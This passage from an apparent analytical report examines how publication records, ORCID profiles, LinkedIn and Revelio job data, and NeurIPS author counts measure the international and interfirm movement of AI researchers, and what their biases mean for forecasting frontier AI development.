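| 2018 | 1 | China |
| 2019 | 2 | China |
| 2020 | 2 | United States, China |
| 2021 | 2 | United States, China |
| 2022 | 2 | United States, China |
| 2023 | 1 | China |

Under Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' rule, Chen becomes a directional traveller in 2020 by adding an American affiliation while keeping a Chinese one. The American affiliation disappears in 2023, but the Chinese one remains, so this does not count as a break with the country of origin. Chen never counts as a migrant, and the migration flow between the two countries is zero in both directions.

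Under Siraj and colleagues' rule, Chen counts as emigrating in 2020 because the American university comes first on two papers in a row that year. The single paper from 2023 is not enough to count as a return, so Chen stays in the data as a Chinese researcher who settled in the United States. If Chen had listed the Chinese university first on the joint papers, no move would have been recorded.

Neither rule records Chen's return to a Chinese AI company with experience from abroad, which is the event that matters most for forecasting. Both rules are still reasonable, because one keeps an extra title from counting as emigration and the other keeps a short visit from counting as a new job.

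### Why published rates of mobility differ so much

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found that 3.7% of researchers were internationally mobile. Siraj and colleagues found that 27.8% of researchers who began their careers in India had moved abroad at least once. The countries, periods and rules all differ, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in how many papers each person has.

Someone with a single paper can't show a change of country from one year to the next. About 65% of the researchers in Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' breakdown by output had published only one article or review, and 1.2% of them were classed as mobile, nearly all because their one paper listed two countries. The share was 9.2% among people with five papers and 20.5% among those with more than ten. Siraj and colleagues included only researchers with 10 to 200 papers and followed them over their whole careers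 instead of eight years.

People who publish more may also move more, so the rise from 1.2% to 20.5% may not be purely an effect of measurement. The data can't separate the two explanations. A forecaster can therefore learn little from an overall mobility rate without knowing the minimum number of papers behind it, and can't safely compare two countries if researchers in one publish more.

The main direction of movement for a country can also depend on which class is counted. Among researchers who migrated to or from China between 2008 and 2015, 57.4% were arriving. Among directional travellers, however, 58.7% were researchers from China adding an affiliation elsewhere. Some of the migrants arriving in China were presumably Chinese students who had first published overseas, because the method counts them as foreign in origin.

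In *Scientists have most impact when they're free to move*, Sugimoto, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at the same data, picking out 12,046 mobile researchers who first published in 2008 and produced at least eight papers by 2015. North America gained nearly 50% and Asia lost 20%. Yet more than a third of the mobile researchers who started in North America ended up in Asia, which Sugimoto and colleagues attribute largely to Asian students going home. They also warn that some of the people they counted as immobile had not moved yet.

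### How ORCID records differ

ORCID's permanent identifiers largely remove the need to guess who wrote what, and a profile can show a move that doesn't appear in any paper. But many of the jobs members have listed ended before ORCID launched in 2012.

In *An Evaluation of Researchers' Migration Patterns in Europe using Digital Trace Data*, Ghirri, Mastropietro and colleagues (2023) turned these entries into moves by sorting each person's jobs and degrees by date and recording a move whenever two consecutive entries were in different regions. They dated the move by the start of the new entry or, if that was missing, by the end of the old one. Members type in place names by hand, so the team had to correct spellings and match versions such as Milan and Milano. About 60% of the people they tracked had listed any education, so moves made as a student would be missing for many of the rest.

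Bohannon and Doran (2018) produced the first large dataset of this kind, *Data from: Introducing ORCID*. They processed about three million public profiles, around a quarter of which included a history of education or employment. They noted that members were disproportionately young and that coverage varied greatly by country.

Urbinati, Galimberti and Ruffo (2019), in *Hubs and authorities of the scientific migration network*, used 2.8 million of these profiles to build a network of moves between countries from 2000 to 2016. They began with a simple index of each country's losses:

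drain index = (departures − arrivals) / (departures + arrivals)

A score of 1 means that people only left, and −1 means that they only arrived. The most extreme scores in 2014 went to places with almost no data. Sint Maarten scored 1 from two departures, and Chad scored −1 from three arrivals. When Urbinati and colleagues dropped every link with a weight below two, Honduras replaced Sint Maarten at the top of the table. A minimum of three put Syria first and removed 61% of the network. Their table also lists only 114 departures and 116 arrivals for the United States in 2014. These numbers are so low for a source of this size that they may be counts of partner countries instead of people.

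Urbinati and colleagues concluded that the index was unreliable and turned to a method that uses the whole network. It gives each country two scores, which depend on each other:

hub score of country *i* ∝ sum over *j* of (*w<sub>ij</sub>* × authority score of *j*)

authority score of country *j* ∝ sum over *i* of (*w<sub>ij</sub>* × hub score of *i*)

Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of researchers who moved from *i* to *j*. A country is a strong hub if it sends many people to places that attract researchers from other strong hubs. The leading hubs and authorities were mostly the same countries.

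This method works better for tiny countries, but it can't correct for who registered. Urbinati and colleagues also ranked countries by PageRank, a related score designed for web pages, and Portugal came ninth in the world for 2000. According to Stephen Porter, Portugal's national research funder began requiring an ORCID in 2014, and Portuguese researchers who registered then could add the jobs they had held in 2000. Portugal's rank may therefore reflect the funder's rule more than migration.

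Publications and ORCID records partly agree. Sugimoto and colleagues checked their 2017 results against ORCID's public file, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues report that the publication method identified a majority of the researchers who were mobile according to ORCID. The overall patterns were similar, but ORCID showed a higher share of mobile researchers. ORCID may be more accurate because it picks up real moves that left no trace in papers, or it may be more biased because people who move are more likely to register.

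### Coverage and the limits of weighting

ORCID has grown quickly, but a record helps track moves only if it lists jobs. In *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID*, Klein and Van de Sompel (2017) counted 2.5 million records in October 2016, compared with UNESCO's estimate of 7.8 million researchers worldwide in 2013. Only 26% of the records gave an affiliation. That is about 660,000 people, or 8% of the world's researchers.

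Simon Porter (2022) reports in *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* that ORCID had 5.8 million registrations by the end of 2018, but only 1.4 million of them listed any work. Stephen Porter cites ORCID's figures for December 2023, when 42% of active records gave an education or job and 32% gave both an affiliation and a publication. ORCID's strategic plan for 2030 gives a figure of 10.65 million researchers active in a year, as of December 2025. If the 42% still held, about 4.5 million of them would have at least one affiliation on record, although a single affiliation can't show a move.

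Registration also varies by field and academic rank. Stephen Porter surveyed staff at 31 American public research universities in 2021, and 72% of the 3,968 who replied had an ORCID. The share was 93% in biology and 69% in computer science, and it was higher among assistant professors (80%) than full professors (71%). Only 16% of those he contacted responded, so the true figures could be lower if people interested in ORCID were more likely to reply. The most common reason for registering was that a journal required it. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so journal requirements may affect them less.

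The differences between countries are larger. Klein and Van de Sompel compared each country's share of ORCID affiliations in 2016 with its share of the world's researchers in 2013. Dividing a country's share of researchers by its share of affiliations gives the weight that would correct for its over- or underrepresentation in ORCID.

| Country | Share of world's researchers | Share of ORCID affiliations | Weight |
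|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 19.1% | 5.6% | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.7% | 17.1% | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.6% | 2.0% | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 2.0% | 5.6% | 0.4 |

ORCID gave a current affiliation for about 9% of researchers in the United States and 2.5% of those in China. An analyst could count each Chinese record 3.4 times to put the two countries' totals in the right proportion. That weight dates from 2016, and an analyst would need to recalculate it before applying it to current records.

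Even with up-to-date weights, the estimated mobility rate could be badly wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 have moved from abroad and 950 have never moved, so the true share of movers is 5%. Suppose also that 60% of the movers register with ORCID but only 20% of the others do.

| Invented example | In the country | Registered | After weighting by country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
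| Movers | 50 | 30 | 136 |
| Stayers | 950 | 190 | 864 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Share of movers | 5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The register contains 220 people, so the analyst gives each a weight of 1,000/220, or about 4.5. This corrects the total, but movers and stayers get the same weight, so the share of movers is still 13.6% and the country appears to have 136 movers instead of 50.

In general, if *m* is the true share of movers, *p* the share of movers who register and *q* the share of stayers who do, then:

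observed share = *pm* / (*pm* + *q*(1 − *m*))

Low coverage alone doesn't bias the result, because multiplying *p* and *q* by the same number leaves it unchanged. The error comes from the ratio of *p* to *q*, which is 3 in this example. Correcting it means weighting each mover by 1/0.6 and each stayer by 1/0.2, which requires knowing both registration rates. An analyst could estimate them by surveying a random sample of researchers about their past jobs and ORCID registration, but not from UNESCO's totals, which don't separate movers from stayers.

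Nobody has established that movers are three times as likely to register. The higher mobility in ORCID is consistent with movers being more likely to register, as is the youth of its members, if younger researchers change country more often. Urbinati and colleagues chose not to adjust their results with outside data, arguing that this would misrepresent the results. Their choice seems right for rates of mobility, though weighting is still useful for estimating how many researchers each country has.

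### Moves to frontier labs

These errors matter less to someone studying science as a whole than to someone watching a few AI companies. Publications show a move only after the researcher has finished a project in the new job, written it up and published it. For example, Siraj and colleagues reconstructed the career of a chemist who began a postdoc in Seoul in 2014. The chemist's first paper with the new address appeared in November 2015, at least ten months later. Their rule also requires a second paper, so anyone applying it at the time would have waited even longer.

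ORCID entries can be just as late. Recorded moves in Bohannon and Doran's data peak in 2014 and then decline, which Urbinati and colleagues suggest may reflect when the data were collected. If so, the records for the last two or three years were incomplete. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, so a lab could hire someone, release a competitive model and be overtaken again before publications or ORCID records showed the hire.

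Posting papers online immediately shortens the delay before a move appears in the data, but only for researchers who keep publishing. Companies with methods to protect may not let them. If someone leaves a university for such a company and stops publishing, the data still lists them at the university, and an analyst could easily mistake the lack of new papers for retirement.

A rough calculation shows how easily publication data can miss a move. Suppose a researcher's papers appear at random at an average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of seeing at least one within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, and the chance of seeing at least two is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>(1 + *λt*). The table gives both chances for the first year in a new job, using invented rates.

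| Papers in the new job | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least two in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four a year | 98% | 91% |
| One every five years | 18% | 2% |

If ten researchers left universities for a lab with the lower rate, an analyst who accepted a single paper as evidence would expect to see about two of the moves after a year. An analyst who required two papers would probably see none. The stricter rule makes the data more reliable for academics, but it removes nearly all the evidence about the people a forecaster most wants to follow. It also makes secretive labs appear to have hired fewer researchers than open ones.

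Many of the people who build frontier models never appear in publication or ORCID records. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running or writes the software for a training run may have published no papers before or after a move. Such engineers can join ORCID but have little reason to. In Stephen Porter's survey, the main reasons for joining were a journal's requirement and a belief that membership helps an academic career, followed by grant applications.

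The published studies also count the wrong kind of move for questions about labs. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues recorded only changes of country, so they would count a researcher who moved from one Californian company to another, or from a Chinese university to a Chinese start-up, as immobile. Analysts can use the same method to track changes of employer, as Siraj and colleagues did before picking out the international moves. They then have to reconcile the many versions of each institution's name, as Sugimoto, Robinson-Garcia and Costas did before mapping Spanish and Dutch organisations.

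### Early careers and slow trends

Publications and ORCID are better suited to questions about students and young academics. They need to publish to get their next job, and they have a reason to keep a profile up to date. ORCID's bias towards young researchers is less of a problem when only young researchers are compared. Their moves also happen years before most of them could lead a large AI project, so a delay of a year or two in the data matters less. Analysts could use such data to estimate how many people with research training a country will have in a decade, but not to predict which of its companies will build a frontier model.

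Recent returns are hard to count. Siraj and colleagues found that 73% of the researchers who left India had no recorded return. They treat this as an upper limit on permanent emigration, since some had left only recently and others may have gone home and stopped publishing. A fairer test would follow everyone who left in a given year for the same length of time, for example by comparing the shares of those who left in 2010 and in 2015 who returned within five years.

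Slow trends are usable as long as registration habits stay the same. In the invented country above, if the true share of movers doubled from 5% to 10%, the share in the register would rise from 13.6% to 25%. The register would overstate the share but still show the increase. If the true share instead stayed at 5% while a funder's new rule raised registration among stayers from 20% to 40%, the register would contain 30 movers and 380 stayers. The apparent share of movers would fall from 13.6% to 7.3%, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that migration had dropped sharply.

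Ghirri and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying only 31 European countries from 2009 to 2020, where ORCID is relatively common and most people could move freely. They found that some regions had a lot of movement in both directions, and that there was no clear division between regions that gained researchers and regions that lost them. The regions with the most movement tended to have prestigious universities, high public investment and well-educated populations.

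Urbinati and colleagues found a similar pattern worldwide, with overlap between hubs and authorities. A net flow close to zero can therefore belong to a research centre with thousands of arrivals and departures, or to a place that few researchers enter or leave. Total movement distinguishes the two, but it seems to identify places that are already strong, which limits its use for predicting new ones.

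For a long-range forecast, the number of people in each country who publish for the first time may be more useful than either. The same records contain it, and counting it doesn't require a rule for deciding who has moved.

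## Tracking moves through LinkedIn and other job profiles

Engineers who never publish a paper often keep an online profile that lists their employers, job titles and locations, and they can add a new job the day it starts. LinkedIn turns such profiles into totals for each country, which Stanford University and the OECD publish as indicators. Revelio Labs, a data company, supplies individual employment histories from profiles, so researchers can follow people from one company to another.

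### From a profile to a migration rate

According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills, such as machine learning, or have ever held an AI job, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. Members add these skills themselves. LinkedIn puts skills in using AI tools in a separate category, AI literacy, which doesn't count towards AI talent.

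LinkedIn then looks for changes of location. If a member's profile changes from Paris to London, LinkedIn counts one departure from France and one arrival in the United Kingdom. It counts the move when the member updates the profile, so if someone moves in November and edits the profile in February, LinkedIn would seem to count the move in the wrong year.

The published rate for each country is:

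net rate = 10,000 × (arrivals − departures) / LinkedIn members in the country at the end of the year

The rate is AI workers' arrivals minus departures, divided by all LinkedIn members in the country, whatever their job. A country with 50,000 members and a net gain of 300 AI workers would have a rate of 60 per 10,000 members, while one with 5 million members and a net gain of 3,000 would have a rate of 6. The second country's gain probably matters more for frontier AI, because a frontier lab needs a certain number of experienced staff however large the population around it.

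Countries can also rank differently when net migration is divided by AI talent instead of all LinkedIn members. In 2025, the net gain per 10,000 members was 1.36 in Singapore and 1.22 in the United States. AI talent made up 1.82% of members in Singapore and 0.88% in the United States, though the US share comes from an undated Stanford HAI example. Dividing by AI talent gives a net gain of about 0.7% for Singapore and 1.4% for the United States.

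### The rankings for 2025

Stanford HAI gives two sets of national rates for 2025, one in a ranking of the top 15 and one in a chart of trends in 50 countries and territories. The two sets differ, and Stanford HAI doesn't explain why. The table shows the top ten from the ranking.

| Country or territory | Rate in the ranking | Rate in the trend chart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 7.76 |
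| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Australia | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Switzerland | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Singapore | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Canada | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Hong Kong | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| United Kingdom | 1.04 | 0.62 |

Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates lead both the ranking and the trend chart, but the other positions are much less certain. Canada is seventh in the ranking but has almost no net gain in the trend chart. Ireland's rate of 2.48 in the trend chart would put it near the top, yet it is missing from the top 15.

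The OECD publishes migration rates from the same LinkedIn data, using the same formula, so its figures are not an independent check. According to its methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, the OECD includes countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force and records at least ten AI hires a month. India falls short of 40% but is included because of its economic importance. The OECD also warns in the note that definitions have changed. Since 2019 the migration figures have included people with AI job titles as well as people who list AI skills, and since 2023 only engineering skills have counted. A jump in either year could come from the new definition.

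None of the seven countries ranked above the United States has a lab that has built a frontier model. Some build other models, such as the Falcon series in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore. Using Epoch AI data that include small models, Stanford HAI counts 74 models by 2025 for all of the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 125 for Canada, 849 for China and 1,618 for the United States. France, with 141 models, had a net migration rate of only 0.16.

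Some of these countries may still build a frontier lab, since a year is a short time to do it, but Luxembourg's rate has been high since 2021 and it still has none. The United States already led in AI before the series began, so its ranking predicted nothing new. No other country in the sample has clearly joined the frontier since then, except possibly Britain, depending on how one counts Google DeepMind. China did catch up, but it isn't in the data. The rankings have therefore produced many false alarms and too few successes to estimate recall.

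Someone who moves to Zurich or Toronto may also be joining an American company's local office. The rate records where people live but not who employs them.

Other measures of AI talent differ from LinkedIn's for the same countries. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. That is compatible with a net gain on LinkedIn if even fewer people left, or if the two sources cover different kinds of worker. The figures for India are harder to reconcile. Its LinkedIn rate was −1.28, whereas Stanford HAI, using data from the talent analytics firm Zeki, describes India as turning from a net exporter of top AI authors and inventors into a net importer. But the Indian news site ThePrint reports a net outflow of 16.9 for India in 2025, on a different scale from LinkedIn's,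 and calls it the largest of any country in the dataset.

The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) makes a stronger claim for such data in its *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which calls people with doctorates "a leading indicator of where future science and innovation will concentrate". Their cross-border moves fell by 19%, more than those of any other group it tracks, and English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. If BCG is right, continental Europe's share of scientific work should grow. But that would be far from a forecast about frontier models, which need much more than people with doctorates.

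### AI hiring between companies

Employment histories allow a more detailed analysis because they show which company each person left and which they joined. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, a large study by Donghang Li and colleagues, started with about 535 million employment records from Revelio, covering 58 countries, and mapped moves between companies from 2010 to 2022.

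They labelled a job as AI if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They recorded a move when someone's next job was at a company with a different ultimate owner, and dated it by the year the new job began. They counted it as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job, so an AI engineer who becomes a general manager elsewhere counts, but a physicist or programmer moving into a first AI job doesn't.

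Two of the study's restrictions matter greatly for forecasting. It covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, which leaves out universities as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, both private throughout the period. It also counts only moves between companies headquartered in the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia), so it excludes all moves between regions and leaves out China entirely.

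AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Its Gini index, which is 0 when every hiring company takes on the same number of people and near 1 when a few take almost everyone, rose from 0.602 to 0.785, while the index for other jobs stayed near 0.885. The leading companies kept changing, however. Li and colleagues defined the core of each network as the top tenth of companies by PageRank and measured what share of core companies remained in the core from one year to the next.

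| | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of hiring companies, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of hiring companies, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

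Companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted more than their share of later hires. The study models a company's chance of making the next hire as proportional to its past hires raised to the power *α*. For AI jobs, it estimates *α* at 1.046 in the United States and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. A company with ten times as many past hires as another would be about 11 times as likely to make the next one in the United States, and 17 times as likely in Southeast Asia. For other American jobs, it would be about nine times as likely. The estimate can't show whether early hires attract later ones or whether some companies are better places to work.

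Small numbers may explain part of both results. In 2010 only eight Southeast Asian companies hired anyone in the AI data, and all eight hired the same number, which counts as perfect equality. Some of the rise in concentration could come from Revelio picking up more hires over time. A company with few AI hires can also enter or leave the core because of two or three people, so turnover should be higher among AI jobs than in the much larger network of other jobs.

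**Network position and market value.** PageRank gives a company a high score when it hires from companies that themselves score highly:

score of company *i* = 0.15 / *N* + 0.85 × sum over *j* of (score of *j* × share of *j*'s leavers who join *i*)

Here *N* is the number of companies. If a company with a score of 0.10 loses 20 AI workers and five of them join the same rival, those five moves add 0.85 × 0.10 × 5/20, or about 0.02, to the rival's score.

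Li and colleagues then tested whether changes in a company's score preceded changes in its enterprise value (roughly, its shares and debt minus its cash). They used 20,413 annual observations of 3,329 companies and controlled for fixed differences between companies, yearly changes common to all of them, assets, cash, and numbers of AI and other employees. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year (margin of error about 0.9% to 3.7%). The association with earnings was weaker and not clearly different from zero.

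That is a small effect. It was about 6% without the controls for size and finances, so those controls remove more than half of the raw association. On its own, network position accounted for 0.4% of the variation in value within companies over time, compared with 1.0% for the number of AI employees.

In a second test, Li and colleagues paired each company that climbed sharply in the AI network between 2013 and 2019 with one in the same region and industry that had a similar record but did not climb sharply. Across 136 cases, the climbers were worth about 10% more afterwards, although the margin of error runs from below 1% to 21%. Their revenue rose too. The pairs had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes it less likely that the climbers were already pulling ahead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better prospects may still have attracted both recruits and investors.

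None of this measures the ability to build AI models. In 2022 the most central American companies were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, but JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors also made the top ten. Accenture, Capgemini and Airbus led in Europe. These companies hire many data scientists, and investors may have good reasons to value them more highly, but most have never tried to build a frontier model. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that year, could not appear in the ranking because it was private. A test of whether network position predicts frontier capability would have to include private labs and replace market value with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

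### Does it matter where the recruits come from?

If migration spreads know-how, hires from companies that do a lot of AI work should help a new employer more than other hires do. Wang, Feng and Sun tested this in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), using about 460 million American job records from Revelio, dated 2010 to 2023. They studied 3,502 listed American companies, of which 2,189 hired AI workers during the period. The recruits' previous employers included universities and private companies.

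For each company they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = sum over previous employers of (AI share of that employer's staff × its share of the company's AI recruits)

Suppose a company recruits three AI workers from an employer where 2% of staff work in AI, and one from an employer where 10% do. Its AI pool is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%.

Wang and colleagues then estimated how a company's sales depended on its AI pool, holding constant its capital, materials, and numbers of AI and other workers. The coefficient was 0.005, so a company with twice the AI pool sold about 0.35% more with the same inputs. When they also controlled for recruits in other IT jobs, the coefficient fell to 0.002, or about 0.14% more sales for twice the pool. Much of the first estimate may therefore reflect hiring from technically strong employers in general.

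The study describes AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from traditional IT, relative to the number of workers. Earlier research estimated that IT spillovers contributed 2% to 3%, when IT staff were about 2% of the workforce. AI workers are about 0.2% of the workforce, so a 0.5% contribution from AI spillovers is large for their number. The comparison assumes that the effect would grow in proportion to the number of workers.

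The model compares companies within an industry without allowing for permanent differences between them, which makes cause difficult to establish. A well-run company, for example, may both sell more and recruit from better employers. Wang and colleagues tried to address this with two instruments. One was the strictness of non-compete laws in the states the recruits came from, since these laws limit moves to competitors. The other was the AI pool of the companies that had supplied the recruits. Both gave slightly larger estimates, of 0.007 and 0.008. But both instruments depend partly on where each company chooses to recruit, so neither fully removes the problem.

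Wang and colleagues also conclude that the gains come mainly from recruits who previously worked in "flat" organisations, those with few management levels. This conclusion is less secure because they define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels would score 10,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and four levels would score 10, so flatness is largely a measure of size. The published values, however, run only from 0 to 12. If the variable is actually the number of levels, the result would be the reverse, with the gains coming mainly from recruits who had worked in organisations with many levels.

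For a forecaster, the useful part of the study is its method. Unlike a headcount, the AI pool gives more weight to recruits from specialised employers. An analyst could replace the AI share of each employer's staff with a measure of how close that employer's best model was to the frontier when the recruit left. This would directly measure the frontier experience entering each lab, which the analyst could compare with the lab's later models.

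### Missing people and wrong labels

LinkedIn closed the Chinese version of its social network in 2021 and, in 2023, shut the jobs app that had replaced it. It does not supply AI data for mainland China. Researchers who leave California for Beijing have little reason to update their LinkedIn profiles, and those with outdated profiles still appear to live in California. LinkedIn's poor coverage of China therefore affects American figures as well as Chinese ones.

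Net rates are especially sensitive to this. If *A* people arrive and *D* leave, and the data capture a share *a* of the arrivals and *d* of the departures, then:

observed net flow = *aA* − *dD*

Suppose that 1,000 AI workers enter a country in a year and 1,100 leave, a net loss of 100. If job profiles capture 90% of the arrivals but only 60% of the departures, the data will show 900 arrivals and 660 departures, an apparent net gain of 240. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI researchers who move between the United States and China, so the size of the error is unknown.

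Development Data Partnership's *The digitalization transition in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru* warns that LinkedIn use varies greatly by country and sector, which can bias results towards formal, knowledge-intensive work. AI engineers are likely to appear in such data, but the AI migration rate divides the number who move by all LinkedIn members. If a country's shop workers and nurses start joining LinkedIn, its rate will fall towards zero even if the same number of AI workers arrive.

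People can also update their profiles late or inflate them. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 partly because Revelio's coverage of job changes gets worse after that year. Inflated profiles are harder to detect. In June 2026, the property company CBRE estimated that the United States and Canada had 751,000 AI-skilled workers, up 45% in a year. The State of AI, an online publication, traced this number to LinkedIn members' own descriptions of their jobs and skills. Training new workers takes longer than a year, so much of the growth probably came from existing workers who added AI to their profiles. Any of them who later move abroad will count as migrating AI talent.

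Some staff at secretive labs may not name their employer on their profiles, or may describe it only as a start-up. This has little effect on national figures if the location is correct, but it hides recruits from a study of particular labs, as a ban on publishing does.

Keyword labels cause a different error because they group people who build AI with people who use it or work in related fields. Li and colleagues' list includes machine learning and PyTorch, a common tool for building models, but also ChatGPT, Claude, fraud detection, virtual reality and semiconductor. One match is enough to label someone an AI worker, so a marketing assistant who writes product descriptions with ChatGPT would count, as would someone who sells semiconductors. "Claude" is also a first name, and "ML" can mean millilitres. Wang and colleagues removed 135,550 employee records, about 9.5% of their original sample,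 after finding false matches such as the French *j'ai* and "CV" for curriculum vitae instead of computer vision.

Even with accurate labels, national migration rates would miss most of what matters for frontier capability. A country might gain 1,980 ordinary AI workers and 20 who have trained frontier models, for a net gain of 2,000. If those 20 had left instead, the net gain would be 1,960. The country's rate would be only 2% lower, but its chances of building a frontier model might be completely different.

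### Checks against official statistics

The World Bank and LinkedIn formed a three-year partnership to find out how far LinkedIn's data could inform policy. According to the World Bank, the first phase evaluated data from 100 countries with at least 100,000 LinkedIn members each and built measures of skills, employment and migration. Development Data Partnership's *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI* later used LinkedIn data to compare inflows and outflows, and concluded that these flows give only a partial view of brain drain and brain gain.

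Online data can track general migration well. The World Bank's *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online data* reports estimates with a correlation of 0.98 with New Zealand's official statistics and 0.94 with those of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. These results cover migrants of all kinds, so they don't validate LinkedIn's figures for AI workers. Correlation also shows only that two series rise and fall together, so estimates exactly twice as high as the truth would have a correlation of 1. Even if arrivals and departures each matched official figures closely, the difference between them could have the wrong sign, as in the example above.

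Analysts can correct some of the errors. An OECD working paper, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, uses job advertisements instead of profiles. It measures how often advertisements in each occupation ask for AI skills, then multiplies that rate by the number of people in the occupation according to official labour force surveys. If the rate for software developers were 10% and a country employed 200,000 of them, they would add 20,000 to its AI workforce. The total is therefore tied to official employment figures, and nobody can inflate it by editing a profile. But this method estimates how many AI workers a country has, so it can't show who moved.

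The Berlin think tank interface tried to fix the labels in *Technical Tiers* (2025), which divides the workforce into AI-literate professionals, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. Its later brief, *Talent in, talent out*, applies this approach to data from September 2025 and compares flows with the previous year's. The top tier, AI researchers and engineers, is much closer to the group a forecaster wants to follow, but it still includes both engineers who fit standard models to a bank's data and engineers who have trained frontier models.

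Repeated snapshots could help correct for profiles that are updated late. Suppose a September snapshot shows 600 moves from the first half of the year, and a snapshot a year later shows 800 for the same months. The first snapshot captured 75% of the moves visible a year later, so an analyst could estimate moves in the first half of the second year by dividing the second snapshot's count for those months by 0.75. This works only if people take about as long to update their profiles each year, and it still misses people who never update them.

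Weighting can correct for low membership, for example by counting each Indian profile several times, but it can't correct for a group that has no profiles. Official surveys can't supply the missing numbers for frontier researchers either. If a country had 30 million workers, 200 of whom had trained frontier models, a random survey of 50,000 workers would probably include none of them. To study a group that small, an analyst has to start from a list of names.

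## Counting the authors of conference papers and model reports

AI conferences publish the authors' names with each paper they accept, and some companies name the people who worked on a model in its technical report. An analyst can look up where each person studied and worked. The best-known count of this kind covers NeurIPS authors, and another covers the people named on DeepSeek's papers.

### The Global AI Talent Tracker

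The think tank MacroPolo first studied authors at NeurIPS 2018. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers made up about 9% of authors with papers chosen for oral presentation, the most elite group, and about 25% of those in a broader upper tier. The think tank then set up the Global AI Talent Tracker, which follows NeurIPS authors from their undergraduate degree through graduate school to their workplace. The first two editions covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment produced the third edition, on the 2025 conference.

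The first edition traced 675 authors, and the second also used a small random sample. The third covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The data came from OpenReview, NeurIPS's submission platform, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the histories and people checked the results.

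The table compares the three editions. Most of the 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* (The Asia Business Daily).

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
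| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Carnegie's pages give slightly different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang of Carnegie report that 42% of researchers were in the United States and 28% in China, while Carnegie's 2026 page gives 46% and 27%. The American share fell by either 8 or 12 points between 2022 and 2025, depending on which 2022 figure is used, but China's rise is almost the same either way. Sources also differ by a point on the share with Chinese first degrees in 2022, which MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gave as 47%.

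### Losing researchers and gaining share

Carnegie's net figures for 2025 appear to be the number of researchers working in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, and the published percentages support this. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives China's share of the 10,280 researchers as 40.6%, or 4,174 people. Adding China's net loss of 1,729 gives 5,903 people with Chinese first degrees, or 57% of the sample, which matches the share Carnegie reports. The same check works for the American net gain of 2,145.

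About 31% of those 5,903 people, or 1,830, worked outside China. Only about 100 people with first degrees from other countries worked in China. China's share of the total therefore depends on training and retention. The share of people trained in China, multiplied by the share of them who worked there, rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2025. Each factor's contribution is its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor for the two years. The share trained in China grew by 11 points, which adds about 7 points at an average retention rate of 63%. Retention grew by 12 points, which adds about 6 points with an average of 51.5% trained in China. The same calculation for 2019 to 2022 gives about 8 points each, so training and retention contributed about equally in both periods.

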